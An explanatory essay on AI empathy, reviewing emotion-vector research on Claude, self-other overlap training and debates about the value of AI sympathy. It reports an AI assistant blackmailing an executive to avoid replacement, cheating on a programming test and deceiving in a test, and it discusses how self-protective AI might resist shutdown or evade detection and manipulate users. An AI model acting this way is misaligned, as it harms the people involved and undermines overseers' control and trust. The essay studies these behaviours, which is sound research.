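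Even with better scoring, the empathy questionnaire can't show whether the model's state changes when a particular user becomes sadder, because it asks about usual reactions. A researcher could instead ask for a rating after each story, as Santiesteban and Bird did with people. But a model could easily learn to report −6 whenever it judges the storyteller to be at −6, and would then appear to share emotions perfectly. Bird and colleagues suspected that some men with alexithymia had followed a similar rule when they rated their partner's pain.

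The Association for Psychological Science's article *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* states flatly that language models have no emotions and don't care whether a user suffers. This may well be true, but the experiments here mostly assume it. If it is true, the models' test scores show that recognising emotions from text doesn't require sharing them, contrary to a strict version of the shared-network model. The scores don't show whether models have some state that works like a shared feeling. To find out, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes, just as they recorded skin conductance in people who had trouble describing their feelings. They would have to examine the model's internal activity while it reads about someone's emotion.

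## How language models represent a user's emotion and the assistant's

A language model's internal activity is much easier to record than a person's. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, and a researcher with access to the model can read or change any of them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used this access to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

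### Extracting an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for an emotion concept, such as "sad" or "proud". Sofroniew and colleagues extracted one for each of 171 emotion words.

The researchers first had Claude write 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, thoughts and dialogue. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged this activity over all the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all 171 emotions to remove whatever the stories have in common. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation that also occur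 in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. If stories about sadness average (5, 2) and all stories average (4, 4), the "sad" vector is the difference, (1, −2). To see how active the vector is at a new token, a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A token with the numbers (6, 1) scores 6 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 4, while a token at the overall average scores −4, so the "sad" vector is more active at the first token.

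The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user isn't afraid. The activity fits a danger the user hasn't noticed, so an active emotion vector doesn't always represent what the user feels.

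In Claude, the main dimension along which the vectors differ had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Other researchers have repeated the extraction on other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two much smaller models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found 0.72 in a version of Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant.

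The second dimension, arousal (emotional intensity), was less stable. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.66 in Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.41 and 0.45 using stories Gemma wrote, but only 0.17 and 0.21 using stories by Apertus. Hollowell got 0.67 but doesn't count this as a replication, because the correlation appeared only in late layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

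Hollowell also found much of the same structure in the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each token before processing context. So the arrangement of the vectors may reflect little more than a model's knowledge of what emotion words mean. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement surprising. Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect what a model does.

### Steering

A vector could be active whenever a text is sad without affecting the model's output. Researchers test whether it has an effect by steering the model. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's internal activity while it processes or writes text, then compare the output with what the model produces without steering.

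Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce the same 50% chance to about 15%.

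The vectors also affect more serious behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. In a programming test, the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. A questionnaire would miss such a state, just as it may miss feelings that people with alexithymia can't describe.

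These experiments show that changing the vectors can influence behaviour, but not how much Claude's ordinary behaviour depends on them or whether a user's emotion produces the corresponding state in the assistant.

### From the user's message to the reply

For a language model, a conversation is a single text in which user and assistant turns alternate, and the assistant is in effect a character whose lines the model writes. To separate the user's emotions from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a suitable reply. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers compared the model's activity at the end of the user's message with its activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

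The correlation between the two was only 0.11. Activity at the colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens (r = 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The model therefore seems to prepare an emotional tone for the reply instead of carrying over the user's.

However, the three correlations barely fit together. If they came from the same data, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to

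0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59,

which is exactly the reported value. That would be quite a coincidence, so the 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of vectors or tokens. The user's message still predicted about a third of the variation in the reply's emotional content (0.59²), even though the researchers had chosen prompts where the two should differ. The figure of 0.11 shouldn't be taken as typical of Claude's conversations.

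The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases, whether the user had lost a job or had just learned that honey never spoils. The rise is therefore probably part of the assistant's usual manner rather than a sign of concern for the user.

Training also made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active before the assistant's replies, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90), so the assistant's somewhat gloomier tone doesn't mean it shares a particular user's sadness.

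The closest thing to sharing an emotion occurs when the user's emotion also suits the assistant's reply. In one example, a user writes that everything is terrible, and both the "sad" and "loving" vectors are active in Claude's reply. The "sad" vector is particularly active where Claude describes how hard the user's situation is to bear. It could equally represent the assistant's sadness or the user's, since the sentence is about the user's sadness. People can also say "you must be heartbroken" without being heartbroken themselves.

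### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current text. In one experiment, the researchers used text about two people with different emotions, and the vector for each person's emotion became active again when the text returned to that person. The model can look up earlier parts of the conversation through its attention mechanism, so it doesn't need to keep an emotion active continuously to use it later.

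Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for activity that would reveal a speaker's emotion continuously, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues with 15 emotions. It identified the speaker's emotion 76% of the time when the speaker concealed it and 39% of the time when the conversation was on a neutral topic, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. They found no persistent emotional state of the assistant, but they don't rule out one in a form their methods can't detect.

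The researchers also extracted vectors from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, but these turned out to represent the act of hiding it. When they steered with the hidden-sadness vector, a grieving character said he was fine and wanted to be left alone. Insults to Claude activated the hidden-anger vector but not the ordinary "angry" vector. Steering with the hidden-emotion vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which is some evidence that they don't work like the emotions themselves, so Claude's response to insults may not be suppressed anger.

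The lack of a lasting state doesn't rule out affect sharing, because shared feelings can be brief. The men in the 2010 scanner study were responding to a one-second shock.

### Two speakers, two sets of vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude represents the user's and the assistant's emotions separately. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They then extracted four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotions during each speaker's turns.

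The vectors for the human's emotion while the human spoke were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion while the assistant spoke. The vectors for the listener's emotion were also similar, whether the listener was the human or the assistant. But the speaker's vectors were nearly unrelated to the listener's. Claude thus represents "the present speaker is sad" and "the other speaker is sad" separately, and neither representation is specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers got the same result when they replaced the human and the assistant with characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

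The shared-network model of empathy infers that a person shares someone else's feeling when their brain activity overlaps with the activity for their own feelings. Comparing Claude with this model is complicated, because overlap can also come from reusing a concept, without one speaker's sadness affecting the other. Much the same "sad" vector is active in Claude when a sad user speaks and when a sad assistant speaks, but it is also active for fictional characters, and seems to represent the sadness of whoever is speaking at the time.

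Whether one does affect the other is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with either kind of vector. With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude wrote as though it was frightened and begged for help. With the other-speaker vector, it told the user that they were safe. The researchers also checked which present-speaker vectors were closest to each other-speaker vector, for six emotions where steering had a clear effect:

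| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest present-speaker vectors | Claude's reply when steered with the other-speaker vector |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile | Apologises |
| Afraid | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant | Reassures |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated | Reassures and offers help |
| Happy | Astonished, disgusted, horrified | Cheerful and eager to help |
| Loving | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed | Grateful, then misses someone |
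| Proud | Amazed, surprised, thankful | Asks warmly about an interview |

So the representation of the user's emotion does influence the reply. But the replies mostly fit a response to the emotion rather than the emotion itself, as when someone reassures a frightened person without needing to be afraid.

If Claude shared the other speaker's emotion, we might expect the same emotion to be among the closest present-speaker vectors. In the paper's lists of the six closest, the same emotion appears only for fear, where "afraid" comes last. Sofroniew and colleagues mention emotional contagion as a possible explanation. Across all the emotions, the pleasantness of the other speaker's emotion had almost no relation to that of the closest present-speaker emotions (r = 0.07). For arousal the relation was negative (r = −0.47), so an agitated user would tend to be paired with a calmer assistant. Contagion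 should produce positive correlations for both.

These similarities are weak evidence. None in the table is above 0.36, and those for happy and nervous users match the actual replies poorly. They could also come from how the researchers made the dialogues. A model asked to write a dialogue between an angry person and a cheerful AI may still make the AI a little apologetic, which would put some apology into the vector for the other speaker's anger. The replies are more direct evidence, but the paper includes only one for each vector, and some make little sense. For example, with the other-speaker vector for "surprised", Claude introduced itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

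### From recognition to reply in a smaller model

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared the emotion in a user's message with the emotion in the reply more directly, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which of ten emotions a person's description of a situation expressed. It was right 63.6% of the time. A method that used only which words occurred in the description was right 54.6% of the time, so most of the classifier's success could have come from vocabulary. With 800 test descriptions, the nine-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

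They then had the model reply to 200 users, 20 for each emotion, and measured how closely each message and reply aligned with the vector for the user's emotion. Average alignment fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. It fell most for furious users (by 0.269) and angry users (by 0.229). Alignment hardly changed for hopeful users and rose by 0.070 for grateful users.

Bollepally and colleagues call this a test of affective empathy, which they define as generating an appropriate response to another person's emotional state. This differs from affect sharing, and a fall in alignment isn't evidence against empathy as they define it, because a furious reply to a furious user would preserve alignment but would rarely be appropriate.

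The measure also has little to do with the model's state while it writes. The researchers got the figure of 0.125 by running the finished replies through the model as plain text, so it reflects how the replies read. They had told the model to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which probably encouraged a calm and hopeful tone with everyone. That tone alone could explain why the replies stayed closer to gratitude and hope than to anger.

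### Self-other overlap training

Some researchers have tried to build a feature of empathy into a model instead of looking for one. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on brain studies in which extremely altruistic people showed greater overlap between their responses to their own and other people's distress, and people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap for pain. The researchers reasoned that a model might deceive others less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

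Their method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers train the model to reduce the mean squared difference between its activations on the two prompts at one layer.

In the main test, the model wants a valuable object for itself, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception:

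| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% |

Telling the models to be honest made almost no difference. The figure for Mistral before training seems to depend on details of the test, since the abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

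The training carried over well to new situations in the two larger models, but less well in Mistral. In a treasure hunt, Mistral still gave deceptive answers 99.7% of the time, while the other two stopped completely. All three still usually identified Bob's belief correctly when it differed from the information they had, so the training hadn't simply erased the difference between self and other.

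The experiment involved no emotions, and it isn't clear that empathy has much to do with the result. A model that suggests a room to itself will choose the one with the valuable object. If training makes it treat Bob's question the same way, it will send Bob there too, which counts as honesty in this test. Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents, and compared their activity with and without another agent nearby. High overlap in this case means that the other agent's presence makes little difference, which is closer to ignoring someone than to sharing their feelings.

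### What a test of affect sharing would need

Researchers could apply Coll and colleagues' measure of sharing to Claude, using the other-speaker vectors for its judgment of the user's emotion and perhaps the present-speaker vectors for the assistant's own state. However, the present-speaker vectors may also become active because a reply is about the user's emotion.

Researchers could have the assistant give exactly the same unemotional answer to different users. For example, one user's dog has died and another's has won a prize, and both ask how many kilometres there are in five miles. If the "sad" vector is more active while the assistant answers the first user than the second, the wording of the answer can't be the reason.

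The assistant's state would also have to vary with the user's. Suppose researchers put both on a scale from 0 to 10 and fit the line

assistant's sadness = a + b × perceived sadness of the user.

An assistant whose sadness stays at 3 whatever the user feels has a = 3 and b = 0. It is always a little sad, but it doesn't share the user's emotion. Sharing would require b to be above zero and the assistant's emotion to be of the same kind as the user's. A rise in "loving" when the user is sad might be the model's version of concern, but it isn't affect sharing.

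A correlation between the two vectors wouldn't be enough to show empathy, because the same words could activate both independently. Researchers would have to strengthen or remove the representation of the user's sadness, without directly changing the assistant's, and see whether the assistant's changes too. The assistant's representation should also have some of the effects sadness has elsewhere, such as changing which unrelated activities the model prefers. Otherwise it might only represent the topic of the conversation. A test of empathy in Singer's stricter sense would also have to check that the model still represents the user as the source of the sadness.

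Sofroniew and colleagues have most of the necessary tools, including separate vectors for the two speakers, steering and a measure of preferences. But they used them in separate experiments. When they steered with other-speaker vectors, they examined the text of the replies, not whether the assistant's own state changed to match.

### Why the vectors can't settle whether a model feels anything

Passing every part of this test would show only that a model has a state that works like a shared feeling, not that it experiences anything. Someone who thinks experience depends only on how a system functions could reasonably count the result as evidence of experience. Others hold that emotions are fundamentally states of the body, so they would deny that a model without a body has emotions, however its vectors behaved. The experiments can't decide between these views, and Sofroniew and colleagues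 say explicitly that their results don't show any subjective experience.

Asking the model what it feels doesn't help much either. When the researchers steered Claude with the "happy" vector and had it complete the sentence "I feel", it said that it was quite content. What Claude says about itself therefore depends partly on its internal activity and isn't just a fixed script. That dependence doesn't show that Claude feels anything, since a thermometer's reading also depends on its internal state and nobody concludes that the thermometer feels warm.

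A model that failed the test might still have feelings that these methods can't detect, or feelings unrelated to the user's. People who share little of what others feel can still be happy or afraid.

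## Does it matter if an AI understands feelings but shares none?

Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, but most people who argue about AI empathy assume that they don't. If they are right, a system that recognises emotions well without sharing them poses a problem for the influential philosophical theory that people recognise an emotion by reproducing it in themselves. Some neuroscientists expect such a system to behave like a psychopath. Psychologists disagree about how much its sympathy is worth to the person who receives it.

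### Recognising fear by reproducing it

Simulation theory holds that people understand other minds by using their own as a model. The rival view is that they apply learned knowledge about how minds work, much as a mechanic reasons about an engine. In 2005 the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued that simulation explains how people recognise basic emotions from faces. Their main evidence was that people who had trouble producing fear, disgust or anger also had trouble recognising that same emotion on other people's faces.

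If people recognise fear by producing a little of it themselves, an injury that stops them feeling fear would also stop them recognising it. If they instead use a learned rule about wide eyes and raised brows, the rule should survive the injury. They could still lose both abilities if the two depended on neighbouring brain tissue, but the same coincidence would have to occur for three different emotions.

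Goldman and Sripada considered four ways in which simulation might work. Suppose Maya sees Tom's frightened face:

- In *generate and test*, she guesses that he is afraid, produces some fear in herself, and checks whether it would give her a face like his. If not, she tries another emotion.
- In *reverse simulation*, she slightly imitates his expression, and the movement of her own face makes her a little afraid.
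- In the *"as if" loop*, her brain skips the movement and goes straight to representing how such a face would feel.
- In *unmediated resonance*, the sight of his face directly triggers the brain processes that underlie her own fear.

In all four, Maya must then identify her own state before she can attribute it to Tom. Someone with alexithymia could fail at this last step even if the earlier ones worked normally, which would explain why some people with alexithymia read faces poorly.

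### A second route to the same answer

AI test scores seem to refute simulation theory. When Williams and Rosman tested GPT-4o on pictures of eyes, it scored higher on average than the students, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. If GPT-4o has no fear or disgust to reproduce, it must have recognised them in some other way.

An AI that recognised emotions without having any would refute the claim that nothing can recognise an emotion without having it, but Goldman and Sripada's claim was about people. The AI's success wouldn't show how people recognise emotions, just as a calculator's success at multiplication doesn't show how children multiply. Most of the models' best results also come from written scenarios, while the theory is about recognising emotions in faces.

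People also seem to have a second way to recognise emotions. Saxe and Houlihan (2017) point out in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* that faces alone are ambiguous and noisy evidence of emotion. Observers identify specific emotions by working out how a person interprets an event, given what she wanted and believed. A runner who finishes fourth in tears may be heartbroken if she expected a medal, or overjoyed if she expected to come last. *Emotions and two senses of simulation* draws on cross-cultural studies to add that social norms and the observer's expectations influence how people read expressions, so direct simulation isn't enough even for faces.

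A defender of simulation theory could reply that an AI's knowledge is second-hand. People who had felt grief wrote about it, and the model learned from their writing what causes grief and how grieving people behave. That is probably where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't support the strict claim, which is about what happens at the moment of recognition. If the knowledge is second-hand, a model should do worst on feelings that people rarely put into words, or on reactions to something so new that nobody has described it. Someone who can imagine being in the situation might still get those right. Existing tests mostly use familiar events, such as trouble with a boss, so they can't show whether models have this weakness.

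Language models may simulate the emotions they recognise. To continue a story about a frightened character, a model has to produce what a frightened person would say next, and Claude uses much the same representation for any frightened speaker in the text. If such representations worked like emotions in other ways too, the model's accuracy would be an example of simulation. The case against simulation theory therefore depends on the model having nothing like the emotion it recognises.

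### Simulated agents that share food

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. They think leaving out affect promotes sociopathic behaviour (sociopathy is a looser name for much the same thing as psychopathy). They want AI to be fully empathic and artificially vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for it.

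Crable explains the reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California. Developers can't foresee every decision a flexible system will face, so rules won't cover them all. People with sociopathy learn suitable reactions to other people's emotions purely intellectually, and this hardly stops them from doing harm. An AI might be worse, because it doesn't even fear for itself. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist who worked on the 2023 paper, wants an AI to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

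Kingson Man, another member of that group, has since tested the idea on a small scale. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, each either fed or hungry. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot act. A fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at the next step.

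The possessor learns from rewards, which it gets for reducing its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from a desirable state. The drive is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when it is fed and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is hungry, so going from hungry to fed earns about 2.94. In the condition that Yoshida and Man call affective empathy, they add half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

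These are the average rewards for the next step when the partner is hungry, calculated from the formula and leaving out a scaling constant:

| Possessor's state | Action | Without coupling | With coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Eat | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Hungry | Pass food | 0 | 1.47 |
| Fed | Eat | 0 | 0 |
| Fed | Pass food | −0.29 | 1.18 |

Without coupling, a possessor never gains by passing food. With coupling, a fed possessor gains by feeding its partner, but a hungry one does better to eat first. Among the trained agents, possessors that could observe the partner's hunger but had no coupling rarely passed food. Those with coupling alone passed it often but indiscriminately, because they couldn't see when the partner was hungry. Those with both passed it mainly when the partner was hungry.

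In a further version, the possessor had to infer its partner's state from outward signs. It learned how its own signs related to its own energy, then used that relationship to estimate its partner's energy, which is recognition by simulation. In a grid world where the possessor had to carry food across, the pair lasted about 340 steps when the possessor only received this estimate as information, and about 2,800 when the estimate also affected its drive. An agent can therefore recognise another's state by reference to its own and still do nothing about it.

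The method worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing their states. If the agents had expressed their states differently, the possessor would probably have misread its partner, as non-autistic people often misread autistic people.

The experiment provides less support for shared feeling than the names of its conditions suggest. An agent whose only reward is its own state has no reason to help anyone, so the failure of mere observation follows almost directly from the design. Coupling makes the partner's hunger count in the possessor's reward without making the possessor hungry, which is at least as close to concern as to affect sharing. Training the possessor to care whether its partner was fed would have produced the same result.

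### The comparison with psychopathy

Psychopathy raises the same difficulty. It combines little concern for others with little sharing of their feelings, so we can't tell from it which of the two leads to harm. Crable describes sociopaths as feeling little or no concern for other people's pain, but presents the lack of shared feeling as the thing to fix.

Doing harm usually also requires a motive. Someone with psychopathy may cheat a friend because they want the money. An AI that feels nothing might want nothing, though a system trained to pursue goals can act as if it wants something. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude used blackmail much more often when researchers strengthened its "desperate" vector, a representation of an emotion that was apparently about the assistant's own situation.

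This is a problem for artificial vulnerability. Crable describes a proposal to give an AI internal variables that stand for its "integrity" or "health" and have it keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But a machine that protects its own integrity has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off or change it. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection, and a vulnerable AI would have the same incentive. Coupling its welfare to ours would help only if the coupling was strong and the AI couldn't weaken it. People who find another person's distress unbearable can weaken the coupling by leaving, which the simulated possessors couldn't do.

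Crable also reports that models sometimes turn hostile without an obvious cause. According to Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the university, one model began to make racist remarks and talk about killing humans after it was told that Paris is the capital of Germany. If the model feels nothing now, it presumably felt nothing before the false statement either, so the absence of feeling can't by itself explain the change. Lulla has also found it easy to prompt chatbots into psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic personas, whereas strongly prosocial prompts made them fairly neutral. This is a good reason to worry about how stable their behaviour is, but it doesn't show that shared feeling would make it more stable.

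The more convincing part of the comparison is about manipulation. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) points out that a person can use an understanding of someone's emotions to exploit them, and asks whether developers are creating "psychopathic" machines. An AI that can tell when a user is lonely could suggest calling a friend or keep the user chatting until midnight, depending on what its developers train it to achieve. A company that wants more hours of use could build a manipulative product whether or not the AI feels anything.

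### Bloom's case for compassion

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to helping them. One child with a name and a photograph moves people more than thousands of children in a statistic. Sharing feelings also favours people who are nearby or similar to the observer, and it is tiring. Bloom recommends rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare and then reasoning about what would improve it. Someone deciding which hospital to fund doesn't need to feel each patient's pain and might choose worse if they did.

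Bloom and three other researchers later applied similar points to AI. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people grew tired of empathising, empathised more readily with their own ethnic or religious group, and treated others unfairly to benefit someone they empathised with. The four researchers found none of these faults in their own conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and Rosman also consider high cognitive and low affective empathy an advantage in language models, because the models can offer support without fatigue or bias.

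The claim about fatigue is plausible, but the one about bias is doubtful. Informal conversations aren't a sensitive test for bias, and Zhao, Okawa and colleagues found that a language model labelled the same scene differently depending on which group it had to answer on behalf of. A model can learn human prejudices from text without sharing any feelings.

Bloom's argument also requires compassion to remain when shared feeling is gone. An AI that understands suffering but is indifferent to it lacks the compassion he recommends, so the important question is whether an AI has anything that works like concern. Kind wording doesn't settle this, nor does a "loving" vector that becomes active before replies of every sort. Better evidence would be reliably acting for a user's benefit when this conflicts with the system's other goals and when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Developers could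 aim for that directly. In people, concern may develop partly through sharing others' distress in childhood, but a machine needn't acquire it the same way.

### Autism in the dispute over moral agency

Philosophers were already arguing about whether moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons and be responsible for what one does, requires affective empathy. Psychopathy seems to support this *empathy thesis*, since people with psychopathy share few feelings and also behave badly. In 2002 Jeanette Kennett offered autistic people as a counterexample. According to a summary by Elisa Aaltola (2014), quoted by Fletcher-Watson and Bird, Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and make moral judgments. In Kennett's view, moral agency depends on taking reasons seriously, which people with psychopathy fail to do. Aaltola defended the role of affective empathy,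 which her paper's title calls "core moral agency".

Fletcher-Watson and Bird object to using autistic people as an example of humans without empathy. They mention this example alongside literature that links autism with terrorism through a supposed lack of empathy, and regard both as part of a narrative that harms autistic people. If many autistic people share feelings as much as anyone else, their moral conduct can't show that morality is possible without sharing feelings. Their conduct doesn't establish the empathy thesis either, because they could share feelings and still base their moral judgments on something else.

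People with high alexithymia would be a better test of the thesis if they really do share other people's feelings less. Most of them don't behave like people with psychopathy. But they may still share some feelings, and a defender of the thesis could say that a little sharing is enough.

If moral agency requires sharing others' feelings, an AI that shares none is not a moral agent. Lacking moral agency wouldn't make it dangerous. A guide dog can't answer for its actions, yet its owner trusts it near traffic. But a person or organisation would have to take responsibility for any harm the AI caused.

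### What a sympathetic reply is worth

An AI that never harms anyone could still give comfort that isn't worth much. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave two reasons for thinking so in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote both in their critical reply, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* Once people know that an AI wrote the words, they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. Human empathy also shows recipients that they matter to someone because it takes time and emotional effort, and a reply requires neither from an AI.

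Experiments with human and AI labels support Perry's prediction about how recipients react, but they can't show whether those reactions are justified. Tagesson and Stenseke say that something's value to a person doesn't depend only on that person's attitude toward it. For example, a parent's empathy is valuable even when the child doubts that it is genuine, and therapy could benefit people who refuse it because they distrust psychologists.

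This is a good point, but it weakens another part of their reply. They expect people to accept AI empathy as attitudes change, and cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which participants found an AI more empathetic after the researchers led them to believe it had caring motives. But if a parent's care keeps its worth even when the child doubts it, then whether an AI cares doesn't depend on what its user believes either.

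Perry has since developed the argument about effort in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), proposing that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them in future. In her reported experiments, the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that half of Ruth's acquaintances would help her through a serious illness. When her father dies, 80% of these people write her a thoughtful letter, and so do 20% of the others. If a letter arrives, the probability that its writer would help her is

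(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Suppose that anyone can have an AI write the letter in ten seconds, so 90% of the helpful acquaintances send one and 80% of the others do too. The probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53, barely higher than before the letter came. The letter may be just as comforting to read, but Ruth learns very little from it about who will be there when she is ill. The example also fits Perry's observation that people lose credibility even when they use AI only to edit their writing.

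Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that empathy must be scarce to be valuable. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people hugged wouldn't have thought the hugs less genuine if they had known about this belief. That is a guess, and a hug still takes some time and courage even if empathy is unlimited.

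They also imagine an AI tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else. This might feel more like friendship, but a company could produce a million such companions as easily as one, so their devotion would be weak evidence of anyone's importance. An AI with a favourite would also lose the impartiality for which Inzlicht and colleagues praise AI.

Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether people benefit from AI's expressions of empathy, without taking a position on whether AI can empathise. They cite evidence that people disclose more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and that disclosing to a chatbot makes them feel as good as disclosing to a person. Their praise is more limited than the paper's title suggests. In *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024), Inzlicht describes the paper as mainly a defence of AI against criticism, including Perry's, that seemed misplaced.

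The paper also lists serious risks. People who get used to an AI's tireless sympathy may find their friends' more limited sympathy disappointing, and may lose practice in comforting others if they leave it to AI. An AI that validates everything could encourage a user who wants to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know when sympathy comes from a machine, but people rate sympathy lower when it is labelled as AI.

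Perry and Daryl Cameron, one of the paper's co-authors, have since edited a book, *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers both the "AI Advantage", where people find machine-written replies more empathic than human ones, and the "AI Penalty", where they find them less empathic after learning the source. The advantage may be narrower than it looks, since claims of AI's superiority rest on replies to short emotional passages, as *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out.

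The value of AI sympathy depends heavily on what other support a person has. Bloom has defended chatbots as companions for lonely people, and *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), an interview in Nautilus, notes that some people can afford therapy or have loving friends and family. Someone with nobody to talk to could get relief from an AI's reply even if the reply is no sign of who will help them later. But if the relief made that person less likely to look for friends, it could leave them lonelier. Perry's argument explains why the reply can't replace a friend, but it doesn't rule out that the reply is better than none.

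### Sympathy in medical care

Montemayor and colleagues go further than Perry, claiming that empathic AI in patient care is "impossible, immoral, or both". They define empathy as imagining how a situation feels to a particular patient, guided by emotional resonance with that patient. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that people don't learn that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. Similarly, they argue, people don't empathise by matching someone's behaviour to their own and inferring a feeling. AI can only infer, so it can't empathise in this sense. They consider imitating empathy immoral because it misleads patients into responding as though someone were emotionally in tune with them.

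The impossibility follows largely from the definition. Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy. They also say that the person providing empathy doesn't need any particular conscious feeling, because their attention is on the patient. In this part of their argument, the AI lacks the agency and the intention to help that direct a clinician's attention. Their objection here is more about concern and motivation than about shared feeling.

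Their evidence from medicine is more useful. Patients tell a doctor more of their history when the doctor seems emotionally attuned to them. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. This matters because patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. Cancer patients also cope better when they sense that the doctor who discussed the diagnosis empathised with them.

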